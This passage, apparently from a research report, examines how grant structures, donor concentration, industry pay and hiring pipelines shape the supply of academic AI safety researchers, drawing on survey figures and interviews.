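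Funding also depends on the topic. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in its call and acknowledged that they leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew. It was especially interested in stress tests of safety methods and practical uses of interpretability, but set a high bar for conceptual research and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. The student with the medical chatbots could have proposed her search for a signal inside the model under "activation monitoring", but none of the areas covered her experiment on whether patients make better choices.

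A lack of grant money therefore seems to hold back many researchers who depend on public programs or work outside the subjects donors favour. It is much less of an obstacle for experienced groups whose work a large donor already wants. A stronger test would be to check which of the 41 teams that reached the Alignment Project's final stage but missed out on funding did the research anyway.

### Short grants, low overhead and slow decisions

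Projects in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call typically lasted six months to two years, which is long enough for several papers but too short to fund a student through a doctorate. A professor who admits a student on a one-year grant has to find about $290,000 to $490,000 elsewhere. She may hire a postdoc or a contractor instead, which gets the research done but trains fewer new researchers.

Some awards last longer. The NSF safety program made awards of up to four years, and the Cooperative AI Foundation gave Carnegie Mellon $500,000 to establish a laboratory between 2021 and 2025. Open Philanthropy's call also offered start-up money for new professors. By contrast, the company Mace AI (2026) is supporting a doctoral student in a safety laboratory at the University of Virginia for one academic year, with an option to renew.

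Overhead causes disputes because foundations often pay 10% to 15%, far less than federal agencies. At 15%, the group in the budget would bring its university about $55,000 a year in overhead instead of $201,000. The funder would get more research for its money, since the same team would cost $460,000 instead of $606,000. But if the federal rate reflects real costs, the university has to find the other $146,000 elsewhere. It may refuse the grant, or ask the professor to charge rent and administration directly to the project. A university with a large endowment can absorb the loss more easily than a small state college, so low rates may push safety money towards rich institutions. It is unclear how often universities have turned down safety grants for this reason.

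Private funders usually decide faster. Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words, aimed to reply within two weeks and hoped to decide in about two months. The NSF program required a 15-page project description and announced the winners 161 days after its second deadline. The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 and announced its grants at a summit the following February, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

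Unpredictable timing can do more harm than a long but predictable wait. By early July 2026, NSF had made only 2,179 grants, according to AAU (2026), an association of research universities. Compared with Quinn's count, that suggests about two-thirds of the year's grants arrived in the next ten weeks, too late for a professor who had to decide in spring whether to admit a student. Britain's AI Security Institute first announced that the next round of the Alignment Project would open in summer 2026, but later told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program was unlikely that year.

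### A few donors, and companies among them

Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the $554 million that the bulletin lists for 2025. It expects to provide 56% of the total in 2026, when it, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation would together account for 90%. These shares are approximate because the bulletin leaves out most government money and may count some dollars twice when one funder gives through another.

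The funders also depend on each other. Open Philanthropy paid for part of NSF's safety program and for FAR.AI's grants, so a researcher with money from all three could lose much of it if one donor cut its funding. The FTX Future Fund, then a major supporter of AI safety, closed in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed, and some researchers lost money it had promised them. Coefficient Giving has started to spread this risk. Across all its causes, it directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than its main backer, Good Ventures, more than double the previous year's amount (Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

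Money from AI companies raises a different problem, because the research may be about the company funding it. Drug trials funded by manufacturers report favourable results more often than independent trials do. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for AI safety research.

The risk depends on what the company controls. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, but its money went into a pool, and outside experts and a moderation board assessed the proposals. A grantee who criticises OpenAI therefore has less to fear than one whose stipend comes directly from the company. The risk will be greater if the OpenAI Foundation chooses its own grantees, because it holds a large stake in the company they may study.

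Companies can also influence which questions academics ask. DARPA (2026) drew the AI Forge research challenges partly from a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, and industry representatives will sit on the forum that funds and manages the projects. The companies know where their models fail, so their advice probably makes the research more useful. But they have little reason to propose a study of whether their own chatbots have harmed users, and a professor who writes four proposals a year may not propose one either if no call for proposals includes the topic.

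## Do hiring, promotion and industry pay draw researchers away?

A university can use a safety grant only if it has a professor to lead the project and students who want to work on it. Companies compete for both, but hire far more new graduates than established professors. People who join a company's safety team still do safety research, but the company has a say in what they study and publish, and they usually stop training doctoral students.

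### From doctoral student to tenured professor

Computing departments accept roughly one in eight doctoral applications, judging by figures in the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of its 2025 Taulbee Survey. Admission usually depends on grades, references, research experience and whether a professor wants the student. Once admitted, the student needs that professor's support for her choice of topic.

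Students interested in AI alignment may have struggled to get that support in the past. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Documented cases of advisers blocking a topic are harder to find, though some of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed had advisers who opposed human studies.

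Researchers now often face pressure to move into safety work rather than away from it. Saphra says safety is a very hot topic and that universities have plenty of students for it. In a 2024 paper, she and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that demand for advisers had pushed some language-processing researchers into interpretability. But Krueger and Saphra both made careers in the field, and articles about safety are unlikely to quote students whose advisers talked them out of it in 2019.

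Most future professors need another job after the doctorate before a university will hire them as faculty. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that 38% of new assistant professors in 2025 had recently been postdocs, 34% came from other universities and 17% came straight from a doctorate. Search committees generally look for papers at leading conferences, strong references and a research plan that can attract grants.

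Universities have few faculty jobs for new PhDs. Departments in the survey awarded about 2,200 doctorates and filled 303 assistant professorships, or about one for every seven doctorates. Most new PhDs would therefore have to work somewhere else even if companies paid no better than universities.

The survey counts searches by rank, not by subject, so it can't show how many posts name AI safety or how safety researchers fare when they apply for general machine-learning posts. Some safety researchers do get hired. Saphra is moving to a professorship at Boston University, and Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, is now a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School. The Kennedy School teaches public policy, so his appointment is weak evidence of how a computer science department would have judged him.

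An assistant professor usually has about six years to earn tenure, which makes the job permanent. A tenure committee looks at her papers, citations, grants and teaching, and asks senior professors elsewhere for letters about her work. Someone who has published mostly on forums has little to show the committee. Letters may also be hard to get in a young field like AI safety, because few senior professors know the work well enough to judge it.

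Safety organisations and universities value different references. MATS Research, which runs a training program for safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic recommendations, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", and much more to evaluations from safety researchers they knew. The student with the medical chatbots may therefore have to choose between an adviser whose letter helps her become a professor and one whose letter helps her get a safety job.

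Publishing at AI conferences helps researchers get jobs in both academia and industry, but perhaps more in industry. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020. Papers at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to academia. Helping students publish more could therefore help companies recruit them.

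### Where new doctorates go

The share of new AI PhDs joining companies has fallen from its peak. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), among graduates in the United States and Canada who went to companies, universities or government, 77% joined companies in 2022 and 65% did in 2024. The number joining companies rose only slightly, from 280 to 288, while the number staying in academia rose from 79 to 145. The report argues that this challenges the "brain drain" story.

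The recovery may not have lasted. The Computing Research Association has figures for one more year, though they cover US computing doctorates of all kinds. Industry's share fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then rose to 61% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. AI doctorates could have followed a different path, but they are a large part of the total.

Both sets of figures come from the Taulbee Survey, which the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) calls the principal source on the employment of computing doctorates. On average, 73% of American institutions respond. Departments didn't know what kind of job 28% of their 2025 graduates had taken, so a change of a few percentage points in one year may mean little. Academic jobs are often postdoctoral positions, and people in them can still leave for a company two years later.

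### The pay gap

The table compares pay at different career stages. The doctoral stipend comes from Fortune (2025). The other university salaries are nine-month medians from the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*, current in July 2025. Professors can often add summer pay from grants. The two figures for the top 1% come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) and are in 2015 dollars.

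| Position | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Doctoral student | about $40,000 |
| Postdoc | $66,500 |
| Newly hired assistant professor | $128,000 |
| Full professor | $204,000 |
| Top 1% of AI researchers at universities, 2021 | $392,000 |
| Top 1% of AI researchers elsewhere, 2021 | $1.94 million |
| Meta's reported offer to one researcher | $62.5 million |

Akcigit and colleagues linked publication records to US Census Bureau data on the jobs and earnings of 42,000 AI researchers. Those who left academia for good earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within it. The Meta offer, which Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026) gives as $250 million over four years, went to a start-up co-founder and is a poor guide to what most researchers can expect.

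The pay gap matters most at the start of a career. According to Transformer, a computer science student's stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, which would put that salary near $200,000. A graduate who takes a two-year postdoc instead of such a job gives up more than $200,000 and still has no guarantee of a professorship.

### How many professors leave

Few professors leave for companies in any one year. In the 2025 survey, 109 departments reported 267 faculty departures. Of those who left, 105 retired, 101 moved to another university and 20 took a non-academic job. That is about one move to a non-academic job for every five departments.

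Refused offers are a bigger problem. Universities tried to fill 388 assistant professorships in 2025 and failed to fill 85. Across all kinds of faculty jobs, 46% of the reasons departments gave for vacancies were refused offers, and 21% were a lack of suitable candidates. The survey doesn't record where the candidates who refused went, but some will have joined companies and others better universities.

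The departure figures cover all of computing, so AI departments could be losing more people than average. The figures may also omit professors on leave, so a department could lose a professor's teaching for years without reporting a departure. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) names three economists who joined Google and Anthropic and one mathematician who joined OpenAI, all on leave from their universities.

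Even so, the survey results match Akcigit and colleagues' finding that universities lose people mainly when they are young. In their data, young researchers moving to large, established firms accounted for the rise in departures from academia. By 2019, 68% of AI researchers worked outside universities, up from 48% in 2001. That count includes anyone with at least one paper who published mainly in AI. "Industry" means every employer other than a university or college, so a researcher at a nonprofit such as METR would count as a loss to industry. The data also end before ChatGPT's release and the bidding for talent that followed.

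### Lost to universities or lost to safety?

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won his field's most prestigious award in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. His move added a researcher to AI safety by taking a leading professor out of mathematics, at least for a while. When an academic who already works on safety joins a company's safety team, the number of safety researchers stays the same, but the move changes what she can study, whom she teaches and how much the public learns from her.

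Some safety work has to happen inside companies. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* argues that direct access to frontier models and the infrastructure to run them greatly benefits many kinds of research, including tests of dangerous capabilities and methods for supervising systems more capable than people. The people MATS interviewed also distinguished research from implementation, such as putting a safeguard into a product. Engineers doing this have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and nobody can study that properly from outside. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes moving to another job of this kind, helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

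However, joining a company doesn't guarantee deep access to its models. Transformer reports that some employees say they have little more access than academics do. A researcher who leaves a university to study a model's internals should find out before signing whether the new job includes access to them.

The argument for staying in academia is mostly about independence. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warn that expertise is concentrating in a "Silicon Tower" of companies whose staff use models months ahead of anything the public has. They cite OpenAI's estimate that AI agents do 3.1 days of work for each day its median researcher works. They argue that as colleagues leave for these companies, society risks losing the people who know enough to govern them.

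The same facts are a good reason to take the job, since a researcher who stays in academia works with older models. The choice depends on her project. If it needs an unreleased model, she can probably do it only at the company. But if its value depends on people trusting her judgement of that company, as with advice to legislators or a study of whether a chatbot has harmed its users, it loses much of that value once the company starts paying her.

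*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) is an open letter from Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, to researchers he trained or influenced. If they all followed its advice, outside research would gain many skilled people, but companies would have fewer employees able to notice and fix dangerous behaviour before a release.

Researchers who leave academia publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who left for good wrote 65% fewer papers a year than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia, and obtained over six times as many patents. Some probably left because they were tired of writing papers. The drop may also be smaller on safety teams, since safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are widely cited. But a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal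 staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. Brad Carson, who chairs a political group backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers wouldn't let them publish, though he didn't name the companies.

The prospect of a company job can also influence researchers who never take one. Casper told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of working at Anthropic in the future, and that this could narrow what they study and recommend. Casper has publicly said he will never work for a big technology company. We can't tell from one professor's impression of his colleagues how many projects people have dropped, but it is consistent with Longpre's remark that researchers worry about getting jobs at the companies they test.

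### The shortage of supervisors

According to the MATS interviews, the scarcest people in technical safety research are those senior enough to supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so even well-funded organisations can't grow quickly. They hire people who need little supervision and turn away promising beginners. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's.

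MATS describes its findings as impressions, not a quantitative study. One person conducted all the interviews, and MATS would benefit if funders paid for more training. The interviews covered companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies, so the findings may not hold for university departments. Still, the findings fit what Gelles and colleagues heard from AI researchers in general, who ranked talent above compute.

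Universities are unusual in paying senior researchers to train beginners for years. The median computing department awards 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor, or nine over twenty years. If a safety professor leaves and her department replaces her with a database specialist, nine students who would have trained in safety may train in another field. The loss is smaller if the department hires another safety researcher, if her students find new advisers, or if she mentors juniors in her new job.

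Mentoring at a company or in a fellowship only partly replaces a doctorate. Some of the employers MATS interviewed said three-month projects were often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. They most wanted "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and drop poor ones. A doctoral student has more chance to develop it over five years, partly by making mistakes that a three-month project leaves no time for.

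Growth through universities is slow, though. With seven doctorates for each assistant professorship, only about one of the professor's nine students would become a professor. New computer science doctoral enrolments also fell by 15% in 2025. The number of doctorates awarded is at a record high because earlier intakes were larger, but the Computing Research Association expects it to fall in the early 2030s, which would leave fewer candidates for postdocs and faculty jobs.

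AI could ease or worsen the shortage. The employers MATS spoke to expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. They also said senior engineers get much more out of AI tools because they notice when the code is bad. A professor with good AI agents could run more experiments without hiring more students. But if she takes on fewer beginners as a result, there will be fewer experienced researchers later.

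### Ways to keep people

Professors can work at a company without giving up their university posts by taking leave or holding a joint appointment. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud, then returned and helped found Stanford HAI. Yann LeCun went part-time at New York University to direct Meta's AI research and kept that professorship for years. Such arrangements are probably becoming more common, since Akcigit and colleagues found that a growing share of AI academics' income comes from second jobs, even without counting most consulting.

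These cases show that people can come back, but not how many do. The terms of the contract matter a great deal for safety research. A professor who spends two days a week at a company may gain access to its models and still supervise students, but readers will have reason to doubt her evaluations of those models. The university can reduce this problem by requiring that she be free to publish without the company's approval and by keeping her out of studies of the company. Full-time leave avoids divided loyalties at the university, but the department usually can't permanently fill a professor's post while she is away.

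Endowed chairs can pay for new professors but can't match the highest company salaries. Universities typically spend 4% to 5% of an endowment each year. At 4.5%, it takes an endowment of about $4.5 million to pay the median full professor, before benefits, and about $43 million to pay what the top 1% earn outside universities. A donor with $100 million could therefore endow about 22 chairs at the median salary or two at the top 1% level. Twenty-two chairs would make a big difference to a field with roughly 131 full-time university positions, provided the university creates new posts rather than using the money for salaries it already pays.

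Research engineers would help professors who stay in academia. An engineer shared by several groups could free students from maintaining machines and teach them to work in large codebases, a skill the MATS interviewees found lacking. The salary survey lists only 233 research staff, compared with about 4,800 tenure-track professors, and the median pay for research staff is $126,000 for nine months, far below company pay. The job needs a permanent salary, because an engineer has little reason to turn down a company for a one-year grant.

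Fellowships have the clearest record of getting people into safety research. Employers told MATS that they rely on fellowships to find staff because they learn more from working with someone for months than from an interview. But these fellowships mostly help companies and nonprofits, and every fellow takes up a mentor's time. Fellowships for new professors, which would pay for a year without teaching and a first student or two, could add supervisors instead. They would also let a department improve its offer to candidates who now turn it down.
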